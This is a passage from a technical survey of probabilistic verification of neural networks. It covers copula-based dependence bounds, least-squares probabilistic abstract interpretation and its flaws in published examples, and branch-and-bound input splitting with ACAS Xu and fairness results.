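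Independence corresponds to C(a, b) = ab, Y = X to min(a, b), and Y = 1 − X to max(a + b − 1, 0). By the Fréchet bounds, every copula lies between the last two. However, computing an output probability for only these two extremes does not bound it. For example, the probability that X + Y > 1.5 is 1/4 when Y = X and 0 when Y = 1 − X, but other copulas bring it arbitrarily close to 1/2.

The copula also gives the mass of each cell in an input grid. Suppose the i-th interval for X covers the probability levels from aᵢ₋₁ to aᵢ, and the j-th interval for Y covers those from bⱼ₋₁ to bⱼ. The mass of their cell is the probability of that rectangle of levels:

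C(aᵢ, bⱼ) − C(aᵢ₋₁, bⱼ) − C(aᵢ, bⱼ₋₁) + C(aᵢ₋₁, bⱼ₋₁).

Under independence this is the product of the two intervals' masses.

For the small network with two intervals per input, a single number c = C(1/2, 1/2) determines all four masses. The cell where both inputs are in their lower halves and the cell where both are in their upper halves each have mass c, and the other two each have mass 1/2 − c. Independence gives c = 1/4, and other copulas can give any value from 0 to 1/2. The zonotopes do not depend on c. Only the cell where both inputs are in their upper halves can reach z1 ≤ −2, so the upper bound for that event is c, which is at most 1/2. The two cells with x1 in [0, 2] can reach z2 ≥ 2, and their total mass is always 1/2, so the upper bound of 0.5 holds for every dependence. The interval lists gave 1 even for independent inputs. Goubault and colleagues list combining copulas with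 zonotopes as future work.

### Uncertain masses and uncertain dependence

In June 2026, Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues proposed a method for inputs whose masses and copula are only partly known. Each input has an interval belief structure, a list of focal elements whose masses lie between given lower and upper bounds.

The method describes dependence by two functions, Q_low and Q_up, that bound the true copula. These functions need not be copulas themselves, because the pointwise minimum of several copulas can assign a negative "probability" to a rectangle. Montes, Miranda and colleagues (2015) introduced such pairs as imprecise copulas in *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting*. They showed that Sklar's theorem carries over only in part. Two p-boxes and a set of copulas always yield coherent bounds on the joint distribution function, but some coherent joint bounds do not arise in this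 way. Omladič and Stopar (2019) extended the result considerably in *A full scale Sklar's theorem in the imprecise setting*.

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues use a stricter definition than the 2015 one, which also admitted pairs of bounds with no copula between them. The true joint distribution always has an ordinary copula, and the analysis is sound as long as it keeps that copula within its bounds, so soundness does not need the full imprecise theorem.

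In a small example, X lies in [0, 1] with mass between 0.2 and 0.4 and in [1, 2] with mass between 0.6 and 0.8. Y lies in [0, 1] or [1, 2] with mass 0.5 each. The copula lies between ab and min(a, b), so X and Y may be independent or tend to be large together. The level a separating X's two intervals can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

The cell where both variables are in [0, 1] has mass C(a, 0.5), which is at least 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1 and at most min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4. For a general cell, the lower bound uses the smallest possible rectangle and replaces C with Q_low in terms with a plus sign and with Q_up in terms with a minus sign. The upper bound uses the largest possible rectangle and swaps Q_low and Q_up.

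Now let an affine layer compute S = X + Y and D = X − Y.

| X | Y | Mass of the cell | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0.1 to 0.4 | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [1, 2] | 0 to 0.2 | [1, 3] | [−2, 0] |
| [1, 2] | [0, 1] | 0.1 to 0.4 | [1, 3] | [0, 2] |
| [1, 2] | [1, 2] | 0.3 to 0.5 | [2, 4] | [−1, 1] |

An index map records which input cell produced each focal element of each output. Without it, the analysis would have only the separate lists for S and D. These show that S ≥ 2 has probability at least 0.3 and that D ≤ 1 has probability at least 0.6, because D can exceed 1 only in the third row. The Fréchet lower bound on the probability that both conditions hold is then 0. The index map shows that the last row satisfies both, so their joint probability is at least 0.3.

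Analyzing the next layer requires bounds on the copula of S and D. The analysis orders each neuron's focal elements and picks one element per neuron as a cut-off. It then collects the input cells whose elements come no later than the cut-off for every neuron. At the grid point given by these cut-offs, the lower bound on the copula is the larger of the sum of the collected cells' lower masses and 1 minus the sum of the other cells' upper masses. The upper bound is the smaller of the sum of the collected cells' upper masses and 1 minus the sum of the other cells' lower masses.

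### Merging at the ReLU

The distribution function of a ReLU's output jumps at 0, so by Sklar's theorem the joint distribution does not determine the copula at levels inside the jump. For independent uniform inputs, ReLU(u) is 0 with probability 1/2, so its distribution function never takes a value strictly between 0 and 1/2. A grid line at level 0.3 would therefore require an undetermined copula value.

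Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues avoid those levels by merging every focal element whose lower end is at or below 0. The merged element runs from 0 to the highest upper end among its members. When the masses are uncertain, the analysis cannot locate the top of the jump exactly, so it must merge every element that might contribute to the jump. Strictly increasing activation functions, such as the sigmoid, need no merging.

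The merged element can be very wide. With two intervals per input, all four intervals for u start at or below zero, so they merge into the single interval [0, 3] with mass 1, and the analysis gives only the worst-case bounds.

Goubault and colleagues implemented an earlier version with precise masses and a known copula. Their results for z2 ≥ 2 show the benefit of tracking dependence and the drawback of merging. The inputs appear to be independent, so the copula here tracks the dependence that the network itself creates between u and v.

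| Inputs | Intervals per input | Separate lists | Lists with a copula | Zonotopic list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| uniform | 10 | [0, 0.7] | [0.2, 0.35] | [0.2, 0.3] |
| uniform | 1,000 | [0.062, 0.502] | [0.248, 0.252] | [0.25, 0.251] |
| Gaussian | 10 | [0, 0.27] | [0, 0.98] | [0, 0.1] |
| Gaussian | 100 | [0, 0.186] | [0.05, 0.23] | [0.06, 0.07] |
| Gaussian | 1,000 | [0.003, 0.182] | [0.064, 0.093] | [0.066, 0.067] |

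For uniform inputs, the copula removes the limit on precision that separate lists impose. For Gaussian inputs with ten intervals, it makes the upper bound much worse. This is likely due to merging, because the outermost Gaussian intervals are wide, so some of the resulting intervals for u start below zero and end well above it, and the merged element covers that whole range. With 1,000 intervals, the copula version took 3.4 to 3.9 seconds, while the other two took about 1.6 seconds. According to the slides, the wrapping effect of intervals also gets worse as networks get deeper.

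### Guarantees and cost

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues claim that the full 2026 method gives sound outer bounds, meaning that the true probability of an output property lies between the computed bounds for any input distributions and copula the description allows. The copula bounds hold at the grid points, and they leave open whether an extension to the points in between would remain coherent.

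The rule for cell masses gives sound bounds, but they can be too loose to be useful when little is known about the dependence. If X and Y are again uniform, with ten equal intervals each, and only the Fréchet bounds on the copula are known, the cell [0.4, 0.5] × [0.4, 0.5] cannot have mass above 0.1, because each of its intervals has mass 0.1. The published formula gives an upper bound of 0.5 + 0.4 − 0 − 0 = 0.9. As a result, the method can only place the probability of X + Y > 1.5 between 0 and 1, while the direct Fréchet argument gives an upper bound of 1/2. A finer grid does not help, because the gap between Q_low and Q_up stays the same as the cells shrink. The method is therefore better suited to a copula that is known fairly precisely. Requiring the cell masses in each row and column to add up to the known totals would avoid much of this loss.

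No implementation exists yet, so nobody has measured how tight the bounds are on a real network. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and the lists also grow exponentially with each affine step. Even with two focal elements per neuron, a layer of 50 neurons, the size used in ACAS Xu, has 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. The zonotopic list avoids this growth. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues expect that an implementation will need careful rules for merging focal elements.

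## Least-squares abstraction of distributions

The methods described so far guarantee their bounds, but the bounds are often wide and the lists long. Another approach, also called probabilistic abstract interpretation, gives a single estimate of the output distribution instead. Alessandra Di Pierro and Herbert Wiklicky introduced it in 2000, the year of Monniaux's first paper. The estimate is meant to be as close as possible to the true distribution on average, and it may err in either direction. *Program Synthesis and Linear Operator Semantics* (2014) describes such analyses as "possibly unsafe but maximally precise".

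### Averaging within groups

Suppose a number can be 0, 1 or 2. A distribution on these values is a vector of three probabilities, such as d = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). To simplify it, we put 0 and 1 in one group and 2 in another, and keep only the total probability of each group. This grouping is a linear map A, and here Ad = (0.8, 0.2).

A list of focal elements would have mass 0.8 on {0, 1} and allow any division of that mass between the two values. Di Pierro and Wiklicky choose one division using the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse of A, which we call G. Their 2016 paper *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, which shares its main title with Cousot and Monerau's, defines G as the linear map for which AG and GA are the orthogonal projections onto the ranges of A and G. An orthogonal projection replaces a vector with the closest vector in a given subspace, measured by Euclidean distance.

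When A groups values, G divides each group's probability equally among its members. In the example, G(0.8, 0.2) = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which is the closest vector to d that gives 0 and 1 the same probability. The true probability of 0 is 0.5. The list of focal elements bounds it between 0 and 0.8, whereas the least-squares method estimates it as 0.4.

A layer f also becomes a matrix. Its column for an input value x has a 1 in the row for f(x) and zeros elsewhere. If A′ groups the layer's outputs, the layer's abstract transformer is

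f# = A′fG.

Read from right to left, the formula spreads each group's probability evenly over its members, applies the layer to every member, and adds up the probabilities in each output group. If a third of a group's members land in some output group, f# sends a third of the group's probability there.

f# minimizes the total squared error over the individual input values among all matrices that act on groups. This total counts every value equally, however likely it is, so the estimate is best on average over the list of values but may not be best on average over the inputs the network actually receives.

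### Relation to Cousot and Monerau's framework

Di Pierro and Wiklicky argue that their framework is not an instance of Cousot and Monerau's, partly because that framework requires results to be safe. This requirement allows a guaranteed bound on an average but rules out an estimate, which may be above or below the true value. Di Pierro and Wiklicky want the estimate.

Their other reason is that the two analyses start from equivalent descriptions of a program. Cousot and Monerau start from complete program runs and their probabilities, whereas Di Pierro and Wiklicky start from a matrix of probabilities for single steps. Di Pierro and Wiklicky show that each can be rebuilt from the other. The probability of a run is the probability of its first state times the probabilities of its steps, and the step probabilities are those of runs with a single step. The matrix therefore loses no information,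 so using it does not make their framework a special case of Cousot and Monerau's.

This equivalence requires a program whose next step depends only on its current state, with probabilities that do not change over time. It shows that the two frameworks can start from the same information, but not that they must treat it differently. The argument from safety is stronger, and it is the one that matters for a trained network, which has no random steps.

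The two approaches do agree about which values are possible. GA never gives probability 0 to a value that had positive probability before (Di Pierro and Wiklicky, *Probabilistic Program Analysis*, course slides, 2016). An estimate of exactly 0 or 1 for a group is therefore reliable, provided that the analysis computes A′fG as defined, but estimates between 0 and 1 have no such guarantee.

Di Pierro and Wiklicky also want to use noisy observations, which a safety-based framework cannot accept as they are. In one experiment, a system switches between two states, staying in state 0 with probability p and in state 1 with probability q. Each probability could be 0, 1/2 or 1, which gives 18 models when combined with the two possible starting states. They then simulated 10,000 runs of length 10 with p = q = 0 and a random starting state, and used the pseudo-inverse to work back from the observed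 runs to the models.

Without noise, the method gave weight 1/2 to each of the two correct models and 0 to the rest. With a small amount of noise, the weights of the correct models fell to 0.48 each. With ten times as much noise, they fell to 0.33, and two of the wrong models received weights of −0.12, which cannot be probabilities. Least squares can produce negative weights, although the pseudo-inverse of a grouping never does.

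### Signs of a sum

*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2024) applies this framework to neural networks. In its first example, two independent inputs, x1 and x2, are uniform on the integers from −3 to 3, and both neurons of the first layer compute ReLU(x1 + x2). The abstraction records only whether each number is negative, zero or positive, so each input has the probability vector (3/7, 1/7, 3/7), and the pair falls into one of nine sign classes.

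The analysis gives a probability of 4/7 that both neurons are 0 and 3/7 that both are positive. These values are exact, since 21 of the 49 equally likely pairs have a positive sum and 21/49 = 3/7.

The result is exact because the true input distribution is uniform within each sign class, so GA leaves it unchanged. For example, when x1 is positive and x2 is negative, the analysis correctly treats all nine possible pairs as equally likely, and a third of them have a positive sum. The sums are no longer uniform within their sign classes, since a sum of 1 has probability 6/49 and a sum of 6 has probability 1/49. The result is still exact after the ReLU because it sends every negative number to zero and keeps every positive number positive.

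The analysis no longer matches the true probability for a different input distribution with the same sign probabilities. Let each input be −3 with probability 3/7, 0 with probability 1/7 and 1 with probability 3/7. The sum is positive only if both inputs are non-negative and at least one is 1, which has probability 15/49, or about 0.31. The analysis receives the same vectors as before, so it again returns 3/7, or about 0.43. Attaching masses to the nine sign classes would give lower and upper bounds of 15/49 and 33/49, which contain the true value in both cases.

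Zhang and Wiklicky also treat a small convolutional layer with 16 input pixels and nine outputs. Each output is 0 or positive with equal probability, which is correct for independent pixels with the same continuous distribution. These nine separate results do not determine how often several outputs are positive together. Two horizontally adjacent outputs share two pixels, whose weights have opposite signs in the two outputs. If the pixels are independent standard Gaussians, both outputs are positive with probability 1/6, whereas treating the outputs as independent would give 1/4.

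### Composing layers

Analysing a deep network one layer at a time requires the transformers of successive layers to combine correctly. The transformer of a composition is not, in general, the composition of the transformers, although Zhang and Wiklicky state without proof that it is. There is a counterexample using only the values 0, 1 and 2.

With the same groups {0, 1} and {2}, suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x − 1), the second computes ReLU(2 − 2x), and the input is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The first layer maps both inputs to 0, and the second maps 0 to 2, so the output is always 2.

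| Stage | True probabilities of 0, 1, 2 | Estimated probabilities of {0, 1} and {2} | Estimate spread evenly by G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| After the first layer | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| After the second layer | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

The composed transformers give the output 2 a probability of 1/2, although its true probability is 1. The error arises between the layers, where the abstraction keeps only the fact that the value is in {0, 1}, not that it is 0, and the analysis then gives 0 and 1 equal probability. The second layer sends these two values to different groups, so the lost information affects the result. A single transformer for both layers, A″f₂f₁G, gives the correct probability of 1.

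An analysis that assigns mass to the same groups has mass 1 on {0, 1} after the first layer. The second layer sends part of that group to 2 and part to 0, so the bounds on the probability of 2 are 0 and 1, which are sound but uninformative. Interval arithmetic without fixed groups would do better here because it would find that the first layer's output is exactly 0.

The matrices show when composition works. Composing the two transformers gives A″f₂(G′A′)f₁G, so the only difference from A″f₂f₁G is the averaging step G′A′ between the layers. Composition is correct exactly when this step makes no difference to the final group probabilities. Either of two conditions is sufficient:

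- The first layer turns every distribution that is uniform within the input groups into one that is uniform within the output groups, so averaging changes nothing.
- The second layer sends all members of a group to the same output group, so their relative probabilities do not matter.

These are the least-squares versions of two properties from classical abstract interpretation, which *A Formal Framework to Measure the Incompleteness of Abstract Interpretations* calls forward-completeness and backward-completeness. Neither holds in the three-value example. In the sign example, the ReLU has the second property, and the composition is exact.

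The second property also explains why an example in the slides works. The program computes the factorial of n, and the analysis tracks only whether the running product is even or odd. The parity of a product depends only on the parities of its factors, so no step introduces an error. For n up to 9, tracking only parity reduces the matrix from 18,144,050 rows to 100. For n up to 10, the analysis gives a probability of 0.18182 that the result is odd, which is 2/11, the exact value when n is uniform from 0 to 10.

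Most layers of a trained network have neither property. Even for the sign network, the analysis would give a wrong probability if a later neuron computed ReLU(h − 3) from the first layer's output h. That neuron is positive when h exceeds 3, which happens with probability 6/49, or about 0.12. The composed analysis spreads the probability of a positive h evenly over the values 1 to 6 and gives 3/14, or about 0.21.

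### Grids and the digit classifier

Signs are too coarse for most questions, so Zhang and Wiklicky also divide the space into small squares. In their example, they group 490,000 points on a fine grid into 49 squares and represent each square by its centre. The layer then needs 49 evaluations instead of 490,000.

The saving comes from applying the layer only to each square's centre, which puts all of the square's probability in one place. This departs from the definition of the transformer A′fG, which spreads the probability over all the square's points and applies the layer to each one.

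The layer f(x) = 2x shows the difference in one dimension. Suppose x is uniform on [−3.5, 3.5], divided into seven cells of width 1 centred on the whole numbers. The true output is uniform on [−7, 7], so the cell around 1 has probability 1/14. The centres land only on even numbers, so the shortcut gives every cell around an odd number, including 1, probability 0, which means an estimate of 0 is no longer reliable.

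Zhang and Wiklicky also justify part of the grid method by claiming that every linear map of the plane is one-to-one. This is false for the weight matrix in their first example, which sends (1, −1) and (0, 0) to the same point.

Zhang and Wiklicky test a convolutional network with 887,530 parameters that classifies MNIST digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, and each pixel has 256 possible values. They divide the image into 16 blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and make each block completely dark or bright, which leaves 2^16 = 65,536 possible images. They estimate the probability of each block image by converting about 40,000 digit images to this form and counting how often each pattern occurs.

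They find that a bright top-left corner makes the network more likely to output 3, and a bright bottom-right corner makes it more likely to output 2 or 9. They report no measure of error and no comparison with the network's outputs on the original images. A pattern of 16 uniform blocks looks little like a handwritten digit, so the network's output on it may be a poor guide to its outputs on the digits the pattern represents. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on a network of this size, but provides no evidence that the estimated probabilities are accurate.

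### The pseudo-inverse in the zonotope example

Another example in the same paper uses a zonotope that contains seven points with integer coordinates. The input is equally likely to be any of four of these points. The 7×4 matrix A copies the four probabilities into the matching positions of a seven-entry vector and leaves the other three entries at 0.

Zhang and Wiklicky print G as a matrix with every entry equal to 1/4, but this is not the pseudo-inverse of A. By definition, AG must be an orthogonal projection and therefore symmetric. With the printed G, AG is not symmetric, because every entry is 1/4 in the rows for the four input points and 0 in the other three rows.

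The correct pseudo-inverse is the transpose of A, which extracts the four probabilities from their positions. If the input probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the transpose recovers them exactly, whereas the printed matrix returns 1/4 for each. The mistake doesn't show in the example because the input there is uniform, so both matrices give the same result.

The printed matrix behaves like the pseudo-inverse of a different map, the forgetful abstraction defined in *Probabilistic data flow analysis* (2013). That abstraction puts all values into one group, and its pseudo-inverse spreads the total probability evenly over them. With the correct G, the zonotope example loses no information, because A only copies four numbers into a longer vector. The example therefore does not show what a zonotope abstraction would gain or lose.

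### Clusters and Gaussian mixtures

In *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation to Neural Network Analysis*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) propose groups that follow the data and, as an alternative, smooth curves. All their worked examples use a single affine layer, and none uses a trained network.

The simplest version uses K-means to divide the inputs into clusters and represents each cluster by its mean and total probability. Each layer is then applied to the means. For an affine layer, this gives the exact mean of each cluster's outputs, because the mean of Wx + b is W times the mean of x, plus b, but for a ReLU it generally does not.

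The example divides the zonotope from the previous paper into two clusters of probability 1/2. The affine layer sends their means to points whose first coordinates are −7/18 and 7/18. Suppose a ReLU follows, and the input is uniform on the zonotope. The cluster rule turns −7/18 into 0 and keeps 7/18, which gives an overall mean of 7/36 for the first neuron. The true mean is 7/18, twice as large, because part of the first cluster lies above zero. For one ReLU layer, the cluster rule never overestimates the mean, since the mean of a ReLU's output is at least the ReLU of its mean input.

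A Gaussian mixture keeps more information. It represents the distribution as a weighted sum of Gaussians, each with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the values spread and how they vary together. An affine layer x ↦ Wx + b changes each mean to Wμ + b and each covariance to WΣWᵀ, and leaves the mixture weights unchanged. The result is exact if the input distribution is a Gaussian mixture.

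The published example starts from components whose coordinates are uncorrelated and each have variance 1/81, and it prints the same covariance matrix after the layer. The formula instead gives variances of 5/81 for the first coordinate and 1/81 for the second, with a covariance of −1/81. The printed result therefore understates the variance of the first coordinate and omits the correlation.

The paper gives no rule for ReLUs, and a Gaussian mixture cannot represent their output exactly because that output has a positive probability of being exactly 0. For a standard Gaussian input, this probability is 1/2. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the output would assign zero probability to the point 0 and about 0.25 to negative values, which a ReLU never produces.

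For smooth curves, Zhang and Wiklicky fit a sum of three Gaussian bumps to 13 data points and their probabilities. They try all 286 ways of choosing three of the points as centres and keep the one with the smallest root-mean-square error. The printed curve is about 0.8 at x = 0.5, where the data value is 0.08, so its coefficients appear to be ten times too large.

The paper's rule for a layer f replaces the curve y(x) with y(f⁻¹(x)). This is correct for any one-to-one layer if y lists the probabilities of separate points, but it omits a scaling factor if y is a density, as the smooth curve suggests. For example, the paper's layer f(x) = 2x + 1 stretches the line by a factor of two, so the density must be halved to keep the total probability the same. The rule does not apply to a ReLU, which has no inverse.

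### Measuring the error of an estimate

An estimate without a bound is useful when mistakes in either direction are tolerable. Di Pierro and Wiklicky mention analyses that support trade-offs or speculation. In one of their slide examples, a classical analysis finds that a program may still need the current values of both x and y. The probabilistic analysis estimates that it needs y with probability 1 and x with probability 1/2, so a compiler that can keep only one in fast memory should choose y. If the estimate is wrong, the program runs more slowly but still correctly.

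Another of their examples is an attack on encryption, in which an attacker guesses the bits of a secret key from how long a computation takes. A good guess is enough for this purpose, but showing that a failure probability is below a fixed limit requires an upper bound on that probability.

Research on probabilistic abstract interpretation has long measured precision as a number. Di Pierro and Wiklicky (2001), in *Measuring the Precision of Abstract Interpretations*, use linear spaces partly so that analysts can compare analyses numerically. In 2008, Di Pierro, Sotin and Wiklicky introduced a measure of expected exactness for a given program. The slides use the Euclidean distance between a vector and its averaged version. For a list of 16 numbers, this distance is 3.54 with eight groups, 5.32 with four, 5.99 with two and 7.64 with one.

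Euclidean distance is a poor guide to errors in probability when there are many values. For example, the uniform distribution on 490,000 grid points and the uniform distribution on half of those points differ by 1/490,000 at every point, so the Euclidean distance between them is only 1/700, or about 0.0014. But that half has probability 1/2 under the first distribution and 1 under the second.

A better measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It equals the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event, which is 1/2 in this example. Applying a layer or an averaging step never increases this distance. When the analysis computes each A′fG as defined, the error of the final estimate is therefore at most the sum, over all layers, of the distance between the true distribution entering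 the layer and its averaged version. In the three-value example, these distances are 0 before the first layer and 1/2 before the second, and their sum equals the error in the reported probability.

The true distribution inside the network is unknown, so somebody has to bound these distances or estimate them by sampling. Sampling can also answer the original question directly, as in Monniaux's Monte Carlo method, with a margin of error that depends only on the number of samples and the required confidence. The digit experiment has to evaluate 65,536 block images and gives no margin of error.

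## Splitting the input space to tighten the bounds

The uniform grid behind the zonotopic list puts many cells in regions where the answer is already certain. An analyst who wants the probability of one event can split only the uncertain regions. An output event B has the same probability as its preimage, the set of inputs that f sends into B, by the definition of the pushforward. We can therefore calculate all the probabilities in the input space, where we know the distribution.

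Cut the input set into cells that share at most edges of probability 0. A worst-case analysis of a cell gives a shape that contains all the cell's outputs. If the shape lies inside B, the whole cell belongs to the preimage. If the shape does not meet B, no part of the cell does. Otherwise the cell is undecided. Hence

(total mass of cells proved inside) ≤ P(f(X) ∈ B) ≤ 1 − (total mass of cells proved outside).

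These are the same lower and upper probabilities that a list of output shapes would give for the same cells and worst-case analysis. But the analysis can discard a cell's output shape once it has decided that cell, and it can split an undecided cell further without affecting the others. The drawback is that the cells suit only one event, whereas a stored list of output shapes can be reused for later questions.

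### Four columns of the small network

One example is the event z2 ≥ 2 in the small network, with independent uniform inputs. Cutting x1 at −1, 0 and 1 and leaving x2 whole gives four columns, each of mass 1/4.

On the column with x1 in [1, 2], x1 = 1.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x2 = ε₂. Then u = 1.5 + 0.5ε₁ − ε₂ and v = 1.5 + 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ both lie in [0, 3], so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Their sum, z2 = 3 + ε₁, lies in [2, 4], so the whole column is inside the event.

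On [−2, −1], u and v both lie in [−3, 0], so both ReLUs output 0. Then z2 = 0, and the column is outside.

On [−1, 0], x1 = −0.5 + 0.5ε₁, and u and v both range over [−2, 1]. The slope is λ = 1/3 and the new generators have size η = 1/3, so

ReLU(u) = 1/6 + (1/6)ε₁ − (1/3)ε₂ + (1/3)ε₃,
ReLU(v) = 1/6 + (1/6)ε₁ + (1/3)ε₂ + (1/3)ε₄,
z2 = 1/3 + (1/3)ε₁ + (1/3)ε₃ + (1/3)ε₄.

This lies in [−2/3, 4/3], so the column is outside.

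On [0, 1], x1 = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, and u and v range over [−1, 2]. Now λ = 2/3 and η = 1/3, which gives

z2 = 4/3 + (2/3)ε₁ + (1/3)ε₃ + (1/3)ε₄, in [0, 8/3].

This column is undecided. The probability of z2 ≥ 2 therefore lies between 1/4 and 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and its exact value is 1/4. Boxes give looser bounds of 0 and 3/4 on the same columns, because they give z2 in [0, 6] on [1, 2] and in [0, 2] on [−1, 0], which leaves both of these columns undecided too.

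We now halve only the undecided column. On its left half, [0, 0.5], the zonotope gives z2 in [0, 1.8], so the left half is outside and the upper bound falls to 3/8. The left half is also outside at every later step, because if the undecided column is [1 − 2w, 1], the upper end of the range of z2 on its left half is 2 − 2w²/(2 + w), which is always below 2. After eight halvings there are 12 cells, and the bounds are 0.25 and 0.251. The uniform grid needed a million cells for the same result.

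The saving is so large because the boundary of this event, x1 = 1, is parallel to the cuts. A slanted boundary crosses many cells. With d inputs, halving the width of the cells along a typical boundary multiplies their number by about 2^(d−1), compared with 2^d for a uniform grid. For five inputs, these factors are 16 and 32.

### Branch and bound on the inputs

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, turn this refinement into a loop:

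1. Start with the whole input space as one undecided cell, and with the bounds 0 and 1.
2. Pick the undecided cells with the largest mass, as many as the hardware can process together.
3. Bound the network's output on each of them.
4. Add the mass of every cell proved inside to the lower bound, and subtract the mass of every cell proved outside from the upper bound.
5. Cut each remaining cell in two and go back to step 2.

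The bounds are valid after every pass, so the user can stop at any time. For step 3, the experiments use CROWN, a method that bounds the output between two linear functions of the input. Like a zonotope, CROWN encloses the graph of each ReLU between two lines, but these lines may have different slopes.

In step 5 the algorithm halves the range of a continuous input if that range is finite. It cuts a range unbounded on both sides at zero, and a range from a to infinity at 2a or 1, whichever is larger, so that repeated cuts soon reach far into the tail. The rest of the tail stays undecided but has little probability mass, so the algorithm doesn't need to truncate a Gaussian. To choose which input to cut, it tries each one, estimates the new output bounds with interval arithmetic and takes the cut that seems to help most.

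Every cell is a box, so its probability mass usually has a closed formula. If the inputs are independent, we take the difference between each input's distribution function at the two ends of its interval, and multiply these differences together. The method also accepts mixtures and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from conditional probabilities. For a correlated Gaussian, Boetius and colleagues write the input as Az + m, where z has independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and put the map z ↦ Az + m in front of the network as an extra affine layer. The cells are then boxes in z, and the added layer produces the correlation.

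Bounds on individual probabilities also give bounds on combinations of them, such as ratios. A common fairness rule requires the approval rate of a disadvantaged group to be at least 0.8 times that of an advantaged group. Suppose the first rate lies in [0.30, 0.34] and the second in [0.36, 0.40]. The ratio is then between 0.75 and 0.94, so the rule may or may not hold. If more passes narrow the intervals to [0.31, 0.32] and [0.37, 0.38], the ratio is at least 0.81 and the rule holds.

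### When the bounds converge

Boetius and colleagues prove that the lower and upper bounds approach the true probability under three conditions. The loop must eventually pick every undecided cell of positive mass and cut along every input. The output bounds must converge to the true output as a cell shrinks to a point, which holds for interval arithmetic and for CROWN. The probability that the output lies exactly on the boundary of the event must be 0.

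The cutting rule in their experiments does not meet the first condition, because it may repeatedly leave one input uncut. A variant that cuts the longest edge at every k-th level meets the condition and performs about as well.

The condition on the boundary matters for ReLU networks, whose outputs often have atoms. The earlier network that computes x + (−x) always outputs 0, so its output is at least 0 with probability 1. On a cell [a, b], interval arithmetic gives the output range [a − b, b − a]. This range always includes negative numbers, so splitting never decides a cell and the bounds stay at 0 and 1. Boetius and colleagues call the condition only mildly restrictive, because an analyst can require the output to be at least some small δ > 0 instead. In this example, that change lowers the true probability from 1 to 0. Relaxing the requirement to at least −δ would keep it at 1.

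The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. The implementation does not correct for rounding errors in the masses.

### Results with few inputs

One experiment measures how often ACAS Xu networks violate property 2 when the five inputs are uniformly distributed. It ran on a desktop computer without a graphics card. For comparison, the last column gives the exact rates that Marzari and colleagues computed with ProVe_SLR, a specialised tool.

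| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) |
| 4-9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

Splitting gives useful bounds quickly, but they then improve slowly. If halving the undecided mass takes 16 times as many cells, running for 60 times as long should shrink it by a factor of 60^(1/4), or about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, the width of the bounds shrinks by a factor of 2.6 on two of the networks and 7.4 on the third.

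On a set of fairness problems with two or three inputs, the algorithm solved four more problems within 15 minutes than FairSquare, an older verifier that also cuts the input space into boxes. On the problems both could solve, the algorithm's median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for FairSquare. In another test, which perturbs two of the five ACAS Xu inputs, the algorithm's mean time was 21 seconds. SpaceScanner's developers had reported 33 minutes for their rival tool, on better hardware.

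Boetius and colleagues also built a benchmark to find where the method stops working. Small networks with one to eight inputs predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the task is to check the fairness rule with respect to sex. All the inputs are discrete, so the rule can also be checked by trying every combination, of which there are 38,000 for four inputs and 2.4 billion for eight. Branch and bound is faster than trying them all only from four inputs onwards. It solved the problem with seven inputs in under half an hour but did not finish the one with eight within an hour.

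### Cutting near the boundary

Halving a cell ignores where the boundary of the event runs. Li and colleagues instead use random samples to place the cuts. They use the term "probabilistic hull" for a box that the analysis has proved entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and they look for hulls with as much probability mass as possible.

The algorithm takes the undecided box with the largest mass, draws sample points in it and runs the network on them. If both safe and unsafe outputs occur, it draws further samples and tends to discard those whose outputs are far from the safety threshold. It then fits a regression tree, which predicts the output by a sequence of cuts on single inputs, so each leaf is a box. The fitting rule favours cuts that separate high outputs from low ones and cuts that divide long edges. CROWN then tests every leaf. The samples affect only where the cuts are made, so a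 misleading sample can slow the algorithm but cannot make the bounds false.

The inputs are Gaussian, so the probability mass of a box is found by taking the difference in the Gaussian distribution function between the two ends of each side and multiplying these differences together. For correlated inputs, the boxes are aligned with the axes of the Gaussian instead of the original coordinates.

Li and colleagues adapt the standard proof for branch and bound to argue that the total undecided mass eventually falls below any chosen limit. They do not state that this requires the boundary to have probability 0 and the cuts to eventually shorten every edge. A tree fitted to samples does not guarantee the second condition. In their experiments, they stop earlier, as soon as no single undecided box has more than a preset mass.

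That limit was 0.00001 for property 2 of ACAS Xu. The table gives the width of the bounds and the running time in seconds. The last column repeats the earlier results for the zonotopic list.

| Network | Hulls | ProbStar, approximate | Zonotopic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.015 (47 s) | 0.063 (316 s) | 0.020 (46 s) |
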